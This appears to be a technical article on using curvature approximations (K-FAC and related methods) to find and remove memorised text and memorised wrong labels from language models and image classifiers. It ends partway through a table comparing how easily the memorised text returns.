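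Something similar may be happening in the image classifier, whose Fisher matrix depends on the labels only through the trained weights. This would explain why Bernstein and colleagues could weaken the memorised labels by removing flat directions from the first layer, even though the participation ratios showed no separation.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues analyse a larger linear model, in which they can calculate how much memorised noise hurts predictions and when removing flat directions does harm. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features. Informative feature i equals μᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the example's i-th correct label is aᵢuᵢ. The barcode features are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. They identify an example, like the barcode on a product, but contain no information about its labels.

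In the training data, label i has the wrong sign with probability ρᵢ. This is equivalent to multiplying the correct label by 1 − 2ρᵢ and adding noise with variance aᵢ²(1 − (1 − 2ρᵢ)²). The model fits n such examples by least squares and is tested on how well it predicts the correct labels of new examples.

An ideal model would give the barcode features no weight. In a finite sample, however, some combinations of barcode features match the label noise by chance, and least squares exploits the match. These weights are the model's memory of the flipped labels. They vanish as the amount of data goes to infinity. Deleting them after the fit, while leaving the other weights alone, lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

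ΔR = Tr(Σ) · d/(n − r − d − 1)

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the noise variances over the r labels. On a new example, the barcode features are fresh random numbers with variance 1, so the error they add is the expected sum of the squared barcode weights. Fitting the informative features uses up r of the n examples' degrees of freedom. The remaining n − r determine the barcode weights, and each of these weights has an expected square, for each label, of that label's noise variance divided by n − r − d − 1.

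With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features, 200 barcode features, labels of size 1 and 10% flips, each noise variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the sum is 3.6. Deleting the barcode weights then reduces the error by 3.6 × 200/789, or about 0.91. This cuts the total error by about two-thirds, from roughly 1.36 to 0.45. Most of the remaining error arises because the flips shrink the fitted effect of each informative feature to 0.8 of its true size, which deleting barcode weights cannot correct. With 10,000 examples, the reduction would be only about 0.07.

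The formula holds only if n − r is greater than d + 1, so there must be fewer barcode features than examples. Such a model cannot fit every flipped label. In the example it fits only about a fifth of the label noise, whereas the image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the condition limits the barcode features of a local model, not the total number of weights in a larger network. The formula still describes partial memorisation, so its numbers should not be applied to networks that have memorised everything.

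### When weak signal mixes with noise

The risk formula assumes that we know which features are barcodes, but a curvature method has to infer this from the spectrum. In the barcode model, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ, up to a constant factor. With unlimited data, informative feature i would have curvature μᵢ² and every barcode direction would have curvature 1. Any informative feature with μᵢ² above 1 could then be distinguished from the barcodes by its higher curvature.

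With limited data, chance spreads out the barcode curvatures. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates this with 1,000 samples of 500 variables that all have variance 1 and no structure. Many of the sample's eigenvalues are considerably larger than 1 and many are much smaller, so the data could easily appear to have structure. In the barcode model, the curvatures range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/(n − r). In the worked example, γ is about 0.20, so the curvatures range from about 0.30 to 2.10.

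An informative feature separates from this range only if μ² is above 1 + √γ, which is about 1.45 here. Mathematicians call this threshold the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, give the standard formula for how well the sample recovers a single informative direction when both the number of examples and the number of features are large. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the sharpest direction in the sample and the true one is

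(1 − γ/(μ² − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(μ² − 1))

and at or below the threshold it is zero. An overlap of 1 would be perfect recovery. With γ at 0.20, the formulas give these values:

| True curvature of the informative feature (μ²) | Largest curvature in the sample | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.11 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 0.94 |

A feature at 1.5 is above the threshold, but keeping only the sharpest direction would preserve little of it. Even at 2, about a third of the signal is spread over other directions.

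Within the barcode range, the flattest directions add the most error on new examples. If a combination of features varies little in the sample, the model needs a large weight on it to fit a given amount of noise, and on new examples that weight multiplies a feature of normal size. The error that a pure barcode direction adds is inversely proportional to its curvature in the sample, so a direction with curvature 0.30 adds about seven times as much error as one with curvature 2.10. This is one reason memorised noise collects in flat directions, and it doesn't depend on how many examples use them.

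Bernstein and colleagues also calculated the error from keeping only the K sharpest directions. Lowering K removes memorised noise but also discards signal that has mixed with the barcodes. When few labels are wrong, there is little noise to remove, so keeping every direction works best. When more labels are wrong, the error is lowest at some intermediate K. If signal and barcodes separated perfectly, it would be best to keep exactly the signal directions.

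The threshold depends on how much a feature varies across the whole dataset, regardless of how useful it is. A feature that equals +10 or −10 in one example out of 100 and 0 in the rest has a variance of 1, the same as a barcode's. Its curvature would not stand out, even if it determined the answer every time it appeared. Removing the flat directions would probably remove most of the feature too.

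## How is the curvature spectrum of a large network computed and used to edit it?

One can write down the barcode model's Hessian and calculate every eigenvalue, but a language model's Hessian is far too large for that. Researchers instead approximate the curvature one weight matrix at a time, then use the approximate spectrum to decide which parts of each matrix to remove.

A single weight matrix in a language model with 7 billion weights may have 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 45 million weights. The block of the Hessian for this matrix has 45 million rows and columns, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 8 million gigabytes, and calculating the block's eigenvectors by a standard method would take on the order of 10²³ operations. Much smaller networks have the same problem. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*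 (2016) points out that even layers of 1,000 units give blocks of a million by a million.

Multiplying the Hessian by chosen vectors, the shortcut that worked for single images, gives only the top few eigenvalues or summaries such as their sum. An edit that removes flat directions needs every eigenvalue and its direction.

### K-FAC for one weight matrix

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training. K-FAC relies on the fact that the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is a product of two vectors. The layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W to give outputs z = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount ε raises the output zᵢ by εaⱼ, which changes the loss by εgᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore gaᵀ, whose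 entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. If g = (3, −1) and a = (2, 1), the gradient has rows (6, 3) and (−2, −1).

The Fisher entry for two weights, Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ, is the average product of their gradients, E[gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ]. Regrouping the terms gives E[(gᵢgₖ)(aⱼaₗ)]. If the products of gradients are uncorrelated with the products of activations, this equals E[gᵢgₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ]. The whole block then depends on only two matrices, G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]:

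F ≈ G ⊗ A

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry Gᵢₖ of G with the block GᵢₖA. For the matrix above, G and A together have about 138 million entries, which fit in roughly half a gigabyte.

Each eigenvector of G ⊗ A is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ. The slope of the loss along uvᵀ is (g·u)(a·v), so the curvature in that direction is the average of (g·u)²(a·v)². Under K-FAC's assumption, this average equals E[(g·u)²] · E[(a·v)²], which is λμ, the eigenvalue of uvᵀ.

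A component uvᵀ turns an input a into (v·a)u, which is the pattern u scaled by how much of the pattern v the input contains. Its curvature is high if v is common or strong in the inputs and the loss is sensitive to changes along u. There are as many components as weights, about 45 million in the example.

Merullo and colleagues estimated G and A for OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They ran their 20 million tokens through the model in sequences of 512 and averaged aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the positions. They did this only for the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. For image classifiers, they used 10,000 training images.

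### Why the labels come from the model

The gradient g depends on which output is treated as correct. The Fisher matrix averages over all possible outputs, and a language model may have 100,000 possible tokens at each position. Martens and Grosse avoid this sum by drawing one output at random from the network's probabilities and computing the gradient as if it were correct. This gives an unbiased estimate of G without labelled data, and they found that one draw per input was enough in practice.

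Using the true labels instead of sampled ones gives the empirical Fisher, which takes about as much compute but can be a very poor estimate of the curvature. Suppose the network chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability p. The average squared gradient with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p) with sampled labels, but (1 − p)² with the true label. Both are 0.25 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 they are 0.0099 and 0.0001 respectively.

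This error would be especially harmful in a study of memorisation. A network predicts a memorised passage with near certainty, so the passage would contribute almost no curvature under the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher would also overstate the curvature from an example that the network gets badly wrong. At p = 0.01 it gives 0.98, while the sampled-label value is still 0.0099.

Kunstner and colleagues show that the Fisher and the empirical Fisher agree if the model can match the true probabilities and has enough data to find them. They consider this unlikely for networks large enough to fit almost all their training data. They also report that others have re-implemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, treats the type of Fisher as a setting. Two studies that use K-FAC may therefore be approximating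 different matrices. Merullo and colleagues say they sample labels from the model.

### Rare directions look flatter than they are

Martens and Grosse call replacing the average of a product with the product of averages a "major approximation", and doubt that it would become exact under any realistic assumptions. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) lists a few cases where it is exact, such as a dataset with a single example, or a deep linear network trained on squared error. In that linear network, the sampled gradients have the same spread for every input, so their typical size does not depend on the activations.

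In a non-linear network, a layer's input activations a and output gradients g can be statistically dependent, which can make K-FAC's curvature estimate wrong. Suppose that 1 example in 1,000 contains the pattern v, with (a·v)² = 100, and that the loss is sensitive along u only for this example, with (g·u)² = 100. Both values are zero for all other examples. The true curvature along uvᵀ is the average of their product, 100 × 100/1,000 = 10. K-FAC instead multiplies their separate averages, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1,000 times too low.

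More generally, if the same m of n examples supply both the activation and the gradient, each with curvature c, the true average is mc/n and K-FAC's estimate is m²c/n². K-FAC therefore underestimates the curvature of a private direction by a factor of n/m. This may help an edit to remove memorised text, because it ranks the text's directions lower, but it would also lower the ranking of a rare skill's directions. The example is an extreme case, and how often real networks come close to it would have to be measured.

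Martens and Grosse's error formula also suggests that K-FAC is less accurate for rare, strong patterns. The error is zero if activations and gradients together follow a bell-curve distribution. Otherwise, it comes from interactions among three or four of these quantities that averages and pairwise correlations do not capture. A feature that is nearly always zero and occasionally huge is very far from a bell curve. Even so, Martens and Grosse found that K-FAC reproduced the Fisher's coarse structure in a small digit classifier.

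A variant called EK-FAC keeps the directions uvᵀ but corrects their eigenvalues by directly measuring the average of (g·u)²(a·v)² for each direction. In the example, it would give the correct value, 10. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), this requires one extra pass over the data. Merullo and colleagues use the uncorrected products, but their edit could use the corrected values because it needs only one value for each direction.

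### The curvature edit

The edit removes the components of a weight matrix that have low estimated curvature. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the eigenvectors of G and A, and make them the columns of two matrices, U_G and U_A.
2. Rotate the weights into these directions by computing C = U_GᵀWU_A. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ that W contains.
3. Give each component a curvature mass, λᵢμⱼ. The total mass is the sum of the λs times the sum of the μs.
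4. Keep components in descending order of mass until they account for at least a fraction ρ of the total, and set all other entries of C to zero.
5. Rotate back, by multiplying the new C by U_G on the left and U_Aᵀ on the right.

A 2 × 2 example shows how this works. Let G have eigenvalues λ = (4, 1), let A have eigenvalues μ = (9, 1), and let C have rows (2, 3) and (1, 5). The total curvature mass is (4 + 1)(9 + 1) = 50.

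| Component | Curvature mass | Running share of total | Coefficient in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 4 × 9 = 36 | 72% | 2 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 × 9 = 9 | 90% | 1 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 98% | 3 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% | 5 |

At ρ = 0.6, the first component is enough, so the edit keeps only the coefficient 2. It removes the largest coefficient, 5, because that coefficient lies in the flattest direction. At ρ = 0.9, it keeps 2 and 1.

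A weight matrix can have no zero entries even after the edit removes most of its components. If u₁ and v₁ both point along (1, 1), and u₂ and v₂ along (1, −1), the original W has rows (5.5, −2.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). At ρ = 0.6, the edit removes three of the four components and makes every entry of W equal to 1.

The edit can keep most of the curvature and still remove most of the weights. The squared coefficients add up to 39, and the edit removes 35 of that (90%) at ρ = 0.6 and 34 even at ρ = 0.9.

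Other ways of shrinking a matrix can also raise the loss less than this edit does. By the ½λs² rule, removing a component raises the average loss in proportion to its squared coefficient times its curvature mass. For the coefficients 2, 3, 5 and 1, these products are 144, 36, 25 and 9. Removing the component with coefficient 1 would therefore raise the loss least, but the curvature edit at ρ = 0.9 keeps it and removes those with coefficients 3 and 5. The edit ranks components by curvature alone because flat directions are thought to hold the memorised material.

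Merullo and colleagues edited the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model using ρ = 0.6. They changed two of the three MLP matrices, the gate and up projections, in layers 23 to 25 of 32. After the edit, the model recited 3.4% of held-out memorised passages exactly, down from 99.9%. In image classifiers, they used ρ = 0.75 on the MLPs in the first and last layers.

The researchers chose these settings by trying values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.9 and various combinations of up to three layers. Ranking the components requires no examples of memorised text, but choosing the layers did, because they had to check which edits worked. They hope that a better understanding of the method will make such examples unnecessary.

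*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same steps of rotating, masking and rotating back for nearly the opposite purpose. It applies them to weight updates that teach a model new facts, and keeps only the part of each update that lies in low-curvature directions, so that the updates disturb the model's other abilities as little as possible.

### How it differs from truncating singular values

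Singular value decomposition (SVD), an older way to simplify a weight matrix, also splits W into rank-one components. Their directions come from the weights alone, so SVD needs no data. Each component has a singular value that measures its size, and truncation removes the components with the smallest values.

In the worked example, the singular values are about 6.14 and 1.14. Keeping only the larger one changes the rows of C from (2, 3) and (1, 5) to about (1.1, 3.3) and (1.6, 4.8). Truncation nearly halves the coefficient in the sharpest direction, from 2 to about 1.1, but only reduces the flat direction's coefficient from 5 to about 4.8. It removes only 3% of the squared size of W, while the curvature edit that keeps one component removes 90%.

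The two methods would remove similar things if the network's largest weights lay along the directions of sharpest curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this may happen to some extent, because training could make W most sensitive to the strongest patterns in its inputs, which are the top eigenvectors of A. They did not test the alignment directly, but their SVD baseline also suppressed memorised text. They tuned the two methods separately, and the best SVD edit was in layer 21, so they compared the best settings found for each method, not two edits of the same matrices.

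Truncating singular values always lowers the rank of a matrix, so its outputs can vary in fewer independent directions. The curvature edit selects pairs of eigenvectors, so it can remove many components without discarding any u or v completely. Merullo and colleagues report that their edited matrices kept full rank. They looked at only 20 generated samples per method, and saw incoherent text or missing function words in two samples after SVD edits and in none after curvature edits.

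### How large are the approximation errors?

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each approximation contributes to K-FAC's total error. They trained networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. They then multiplied training gradients by the inverse of the approximate curvature matrix and by the exact Hessian, which would return the original gradients if the approximation were perfect. The table gives the results for a network eight layers deep and 16 units wide.

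| Source of error | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the Fisher in place of the Hessian | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Restricting directions to the form uvᵀ | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| Using λμ as the eigenvalues | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

The eigenvalues are usually the largest source of error, and EK-FAC can correct them. In the network trained longest, however, the directions were a larger source of error, and EK-FAC does not change them. This is a concern for the curvature edit because researchers apply it to fully trained networks. If a memorised passage depends on a direction that is not close to any single uvᵀ, the edit can only remove it piece by piece.

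These shares may be quite different in a transformer, which Hong and colleagues did not test. Their measure also penalises underestimates of curvature much more than overestimates. Along a direction the two matrices share, an estimate ten times too low gives an error of (10 − 1)² = 81, while an estimate ten times too high gives (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

Ikram and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, then retrained it on pictures of clothing while confining the updates to flat directions. At the same level of success on the new task, K-FAC preserved the original skill about as well as the exact Gauss-Newton matrix did. This supports using K-FAC to separate flat directions from sharp ones, but the experiment did not test whether K-FAC ranks the flat directions correctly.

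K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, ignoring the curvature that links weights in different matrices. Martens and Grosse justified this for the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which their training method uses, but found that it did not hold for the Fisher matrix itself, which the curvature edit uses. Ignoring the links adds no error when an edit changes only one matrix, but it matters when an edit changes several. Suppose two weights in different matrices each have curvature 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. K-FAC predicts that moving both by 1 raises the loss by 1. The true increase is 1.9 if they move in the same direction and 0.1 if they move in opposite directions. Merullo and colleagues edited six matrices at once, including the gate and up projections in each edited layer. These two projections receive the same input and their outputs are multiplied together, so their effects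 are unlikely to be independent.

Merullo and colleagues warn that numerical errors may affect the smallest eigenvalues. With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, an eigenvalue less than a ten-millionth of the largest is mostly rounding error. Merullo and colleagues say these errors do not affect the edit, which is reasonable because the edit removes all of those components whatever their order. The errors could affect an analysis that compares some low-curvature components with others.

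Curvature describes how the loss changes near the current weights, but the edit sets whole components to zero, which can be a large step. Estimates based on curvature can therefore be far too low, as in the network described earlier, with a single weight w and a score of w² for the right answer. At w = 3, the network gives the right answer a probability of 99.99%, and the Fisher is only 0.0044. The ½λs² rule predicts that setting w to zero would raise the loss by 0.02, but the loss rises by 0.69, about 35 times as much. The Fisher is small because the probability of the right answer is already close to 1, even though that probability depends entirely on w.

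People who use curvature to train networks take precautions against this. Martens and Grosse limit the size of each step and rescale it using the exact Fisher. In one test, K-FAC steps without the rescaling lowered the loss only when the limit was very strict. In their digits-and-clothing test, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the flat directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. The curvature edit makes its whole change in one step, without measuring the curvature again.

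Bernstein and colleagues avoid the factorisation error by computing each layer's Fisher exactly, but they still face this problem and call it surprising that such an edit works. They suggest a possible explanation, which they have not yet tested. Earlier work on loss landscapes found many directions in which even a large change to the weights barely changes what the network computes. If the edit moves the weights mainly along such directions, a local measurement could remain a good guide even when the edit is large.

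## Does the spectrum separate memorised data in language and vision transformers?

In the transformers that Merullo and colleagues studied, memorised data activates flat directions more than other data does, and removing those directions largely stops the network from reproducing the memorised data. The evidence that curvature is responsible is much better for images than for text. In the larger of their two language models, an edit that ignored curvature worked about as well as removing the flat directions.

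The two language models were OLMo-2 versions with 7 billion and 1 billion weights. The image classifier was an 86-million-weight vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. Merullo and colleagues trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs with 10% of the labels randomised. They estimated its curvature from 10,000 images, recording activations and gradients only at the class token, an extra position in the sequence whose output is used to predict the label.

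### Finding memorised text

The researchers knew which images the classifier had to memorise because those images had random labels, but they had to search for text that the language models had memorised. They took passages of 112 tokens from Dolma, a public collection of training text, and gave the model the first 64 tokens of each. A passage counted as memorised if the model's top prediction was right at each of the other 48 positions, given the true text up to that point.

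Showing a model the true text during a test can exaggerate how much it recites. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) screened text in a similar way with an earlier OLMo model and found 6,831 candidates. Only 634 passed a stricter test in which the model had to write the continuation by itself. But their first screen accepted partial matches, whereas Merullo and colleagues required all 48 predictions to be right. A model that gets them all right will also write the passage unaided if it always picks its top choice (greedy decoding).

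After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 1,000 passages for the 7B model. They used half to choose the settings for their edit and to train a rival method, and kept the other half for testing. (Goodfire's explainer instead describes the test passages as ones that both methods had trained on.) A second test set contained 512 well-known historical quotes. They gave the model all but the last eight tokens of each quote, and it had to supply the rest.

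Some of the Dolma passages may not be purely memorised. The paper's randomly chosen examples include an HTML tutorial, a table of Spanish verbs and a list of numbers that goes up in tens. After the edit, the 7B model got the next six numbers right, then counted on roughly in tens from a wrong number. This counts as a failure to recite in the test, though the model clearly still had the pattern.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found many such cases among passages that a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model could recite although they seemed to be rare in its training data. About 54% were templates, 21% were variants of other texts and 17% followed a pattern such as a number sequence. The rest combined frequent patterns. Some of the passages were more common in training than they appeared, and the model could produce others before it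 had seen them.

### Memorised inputs activate flatter directions

The first experiment compared how strongly memorised and clean data activate each part of the spectrum. The size of a component's response to an input x is |v·x|, which depends only on the activation direction v. Merullo and colleagues sorted these directions by curvature, divided them into four bands and averaged the response to each type of data within each band.

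At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7B model, the bottom 50% of directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to clean text, while the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to clean text. The ratio of bottom-band to top-band activity was therefore about 1.55 times as high on memorised text as on clean text. The two middle bands fell in between, in the expected order.

Singular vectors, the directions used in SVD, separated the two kinds of text less consistently. They showed a clear difference in the last layer and in one of the matrices around layer 20, but the differences did not follow the order of the bands. In the last layer, the top 10% of singular vectors responded 26% more to *memorised* text, the opposite of what one would expect if the largest components held general skills.

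These are average differences, too small to classify a single passage with any confidence. Something other than memorisation might also explain them. The sharp directions partly reflect the strongest patterns in ordinary text. Verb tables and HTML are unusual, so they might activate these directions less even if the model had not memorised them. Comparing memorised verb tables with ones the model could not recite would help to settle this.

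The image experiment largely avoids this problem, because the memorised images differ from the others only in their labels, which are not part of the network's input. In the classifier's last layer, the top 10% of directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorised ones. The memorised images were on average no more unusual than the clean ones, so the difference must come from how the network had learned to process them. Singular vectors did not show this difference.

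How clearly the spectrum separates the two kinds of image depends on how the network was trained. Merullo and colleagues trained more classifiers with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6, changing nothing else. Stronger weight decay generally gave a sharper separation, with a big jump at around 0.3, the standard setting, which they also used in their main experiments. The separation by singular vectors also increased somewhat, but less sharply. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels without a clear division between sharp and flat directions, and a curvature test that works on one network might miss memorisation in another trained with weaker weight decay. Merullo and colleagues measured only activations in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the edit would also work less well when weight decay is weaker.

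### Removing the flat directions from language models

A network can activate strongly along a direction without depending on it, so the second experiment removed the low-curvature components from selected MLP matrices and checked what memorised data the model could still reproduce.

The main comparison was with BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024). It needs a set of memorised passages to forget. It learns an on/off switch for each weight to find a small group of weights that the model needs for those passages, then deletes them. It penalises choosing weights that the model also needs for other text. In Pythia 2.8B, it cut the share of memorised sequences that the model reproduced from 53.5% to 9.1%, while perplexity rose from 21.98 to 23.02. Without the penalty, the share fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 30.08.

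Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried a method that uses curvature in nearly the opposite way, deleting the weights that an approximate Hessian identifies as most important for a memorised sequence. In a small transformer trained on number sequences, the method reduced recitation of corrupted sequences from 34.7% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 97.0% to 87.0%. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation to 0.06% with an accuracy of 96.1%. High curvature on a memorised example is evidently not enough to make a weight safe to remove, since the model may also use that weight for other inputs.

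The table compares the methods on OLMo-2. "Distance" is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the original, divided by the length of the original. A perfect recitation has a distance of 0.

| Model and method | Dolma passages recited exactly | Distance, Dolma | Quotes recited exactly | Distance, quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
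| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 0.860 | 60.0% | 0.180 | 23.59 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 0.704 | 16.1% | 0.625 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD truncation | 3.0% | 0.754 | 17.5% | 0.560 | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 0.005 | 98.5% | 0.006 | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 0.900 | 57.0% | 0.250 | 25.41 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 0.761 | 27.7% | 0.470 | 26.53 |
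| 1B, SVD truncation | 3.2% | 0.781 | 39.6% | 0.401 | 26.94 |

All three methods stopped nearly all exact recitation of the Dolma passages. They differed on the quotes, which had not been used to train or tune any of the methods. The 7B model still recited 60% of the quotes after BalancedSubnet, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit.

The exact scores for passages and quotes are not directly comparable, because eight tokens are much easier to get right than 48. An edited model with an independent 93.2% chance of getting each token right would recite 3.4% of the 48-token continuations exactly, but 57% of the eight-token ones. The distances adjust for length, though imperfectly, since one early mistake can lead to many more in a long continuation. BalancedSubnet's distance falls from 0.860 on the passages to 0.180 on the quotes, while the curvature edit's falls only from 0.704 to 0.625.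 BalancedSubnet therefore still seems much more specific to the kind of text it trained on.

Whether forgetting the quotes is a weakness depends on the purpose of the edit. Merullo and colleagues count it as a success, because they aim to suppress memorised text that nobody has identified in advance. But their appendix also describes the quotes as a check on whether a method preserves knowledge it wasn't meant to remove, and BalancedSubnet did best on that check. Someone who wanted a model to forget one copyrighted book would probably want it to still remember famous quotations.

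The curvature edit also raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, which corresponds to an increase in loss from 2.95 to 3.13. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, but its ranking of the ten most likely next tokens stayed closer to the original model's, with an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1 compared with 0.91 for the curvature edit. In the 1B model, BalancedSubnet had the lower perplexity as well. The curvature edit harmed arithmetic far more than logical reasoning.

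Given a memorised prompt, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often produced nonsense, repeating the word "measure" over and over, while the model with the curvature edit usually produced a plausible continuation. That difference could matter to anyone using the model, but neither perplexity on ordinary text nor the recitation score would show it.

### Would removing something else have worked?

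SVD truncation is the more important comparison for curvature. It uses no curvature information, yet the 7B model recited slightly fewer Dolma passages and had slightly lower perplexity after SVD truncation than after the curvature edit. The curvature edit did better on exact recitation of the quotes, but only by 1.4 percentage points, or about seven quotes out of 512, which could easily be chance. The gap was larger when up to a quarter of the tokens could be wrong, with the model still reciting 23.8% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 30.4% after SVD truncation. So curvature may have helped a little on unfamiliar text, but the 7B results alone do not show that it is the right way to find memorised material.

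The evidence for curvature is stronger on the 1B model. The curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotes intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD, and its perplexity was slightly lower. With roughly 650 quotes in the test, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test compared only one tuned edit of each kind on one model.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD may have worked because its components happen to line up with the curvature directions. Alternatively, recitation may be so fragile that almost any large change to the weights stops it. A single wrong token makes an exact recitation of 48 tokens fail, whereas a model may still answer multiple-choice questions correctly after a lot of damage to its weights.

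Huang and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. They trained Pythia models to memorise new passages, then replaced the internal representation of one prompt token at a time with one from unrelated text. Only some of the later tokens depended on the prompt's representations, although all of them should have if the model had been looking up the whole passage from its prompt. The model seemed to produce the other tokens by ordinary language modelling. On this view, recitation draws on general skills throughout, so damage to those skills will also damage recitation.

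It would be useful to check whether removing randomly chosen components reduces recitation as much, but Merullo and colleagues report no such control for the language models. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro ran one for a different kind of edit in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026). They removed attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. To choose the heads, they trained an on/off switch for each one, turning off as many as possible without raising the loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not use curvature or memorised text in this choice.

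In Pythia-2.8B, this procedure removed 396 of 1,024 heads. The number of memorised sequences the model could recite fell from 20,000 to 2,875, while perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation to 4,326 sequences, averaged over five random choices, so most of the reduction did not depend on which heads were removed. But random removal also raised perplexity to 18.30, which means it badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

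A random edit of equal size would therefore be a poor control by itself, because it might suppress memorisation by breaking the model. A better test would remove random components from layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 until perplexity reached about 22.8, the level after the curvature edit, and then measure the share of passages the model still recited. The curvature ranking would have added nothing on this measure if that share were about 3%, but would clearly matter if it were 50%.

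The attention-head results also show that an edit can suppress a lot of recitation without using curvature, and without a large drop on at least one measure of general performance. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) also found that ordinary pruning reduces memorisation in language models, and that heavier pruning reduces it more. Neither study shows that the curvature explanation is wrong, since the parts removed might also have had low curvature. But the results mean that a fall in recitation is weak evidence for any particular account of where memories are stored.

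### The edit recovers true labels for images

The image results are harder to explain as general damage, because the classifier got better at its main task. Merullo and colleagues applied the curvature edit to the MLPs in the first and last of its 12 layers, the two layers that had given the best results when edited individually. For comparison, they truncated the singular values in the same layers, keeping 5%.

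| Edit | Gives the wrong label it memorised | Gives the true label instead | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The first two columns are for training images with random labels. Before the edit, the classifier reproduced 81.6% of the wrong labels. Afterwards, it reproduced only 3.5% and gave the image's true label, which it had never seen during training, 66.5% of the time. That is not far below its 71.7% accuracy on new images, as one would expect if the edit had removed the exceptions and kept the general rule.

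Both edits left the same share of wrong labels, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The curvature edit recovered 7.6 percentage points more of the true labels, and its validation accuracy was 3.9 points higher. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of directions matters, and not just how much the edit removes.

The edit did not undo all the harm from training on wrong labels. It closed a little under half of the gap to the 77.2% that the same design reached with clean labels. (The share is about a third if one starts from the 68.7% that the paper gives elsewhere for the unedited classifier.)

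Random labels are a much simpler kind of memorisation than recited text. Every wrong label contradicts a rule that the classifier has learned from the other 90% of its training images, so removing the memory improves the answer. A memorised poem usually doesn't conflict with the rules of English, and the directions that let a language model recite the poem may also help the model predict other verse. The image result supports the idea that flat directions can hold exceptions, but it can't show that a language model stores text in the same way.

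### Does the memorised text come back?

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased any memorised text, and they expect that further training or other changes could bring some of it back. Much of a passage can also survive when the model fails to recite it exactly. In one of their examples, the edited 7B model was given the beginning of the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. It still supplied "Privet Drive", but added that the street was in London before continuing with the original sentence.

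To see how easily the model could be made to reproduce the text again, they used a stress test from Huang and colleagues, which shifts the position of the prompt within the memorised passage. A method that blocks only one particular prompt should fail when the prompt starts or ends elsewhere in the passage. The score is the average number of tokens the model reproduces exactly.

| Method | Usual prompts | Shifted prompts |
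|---|---|---|
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 tokens | 9.8 tokens |
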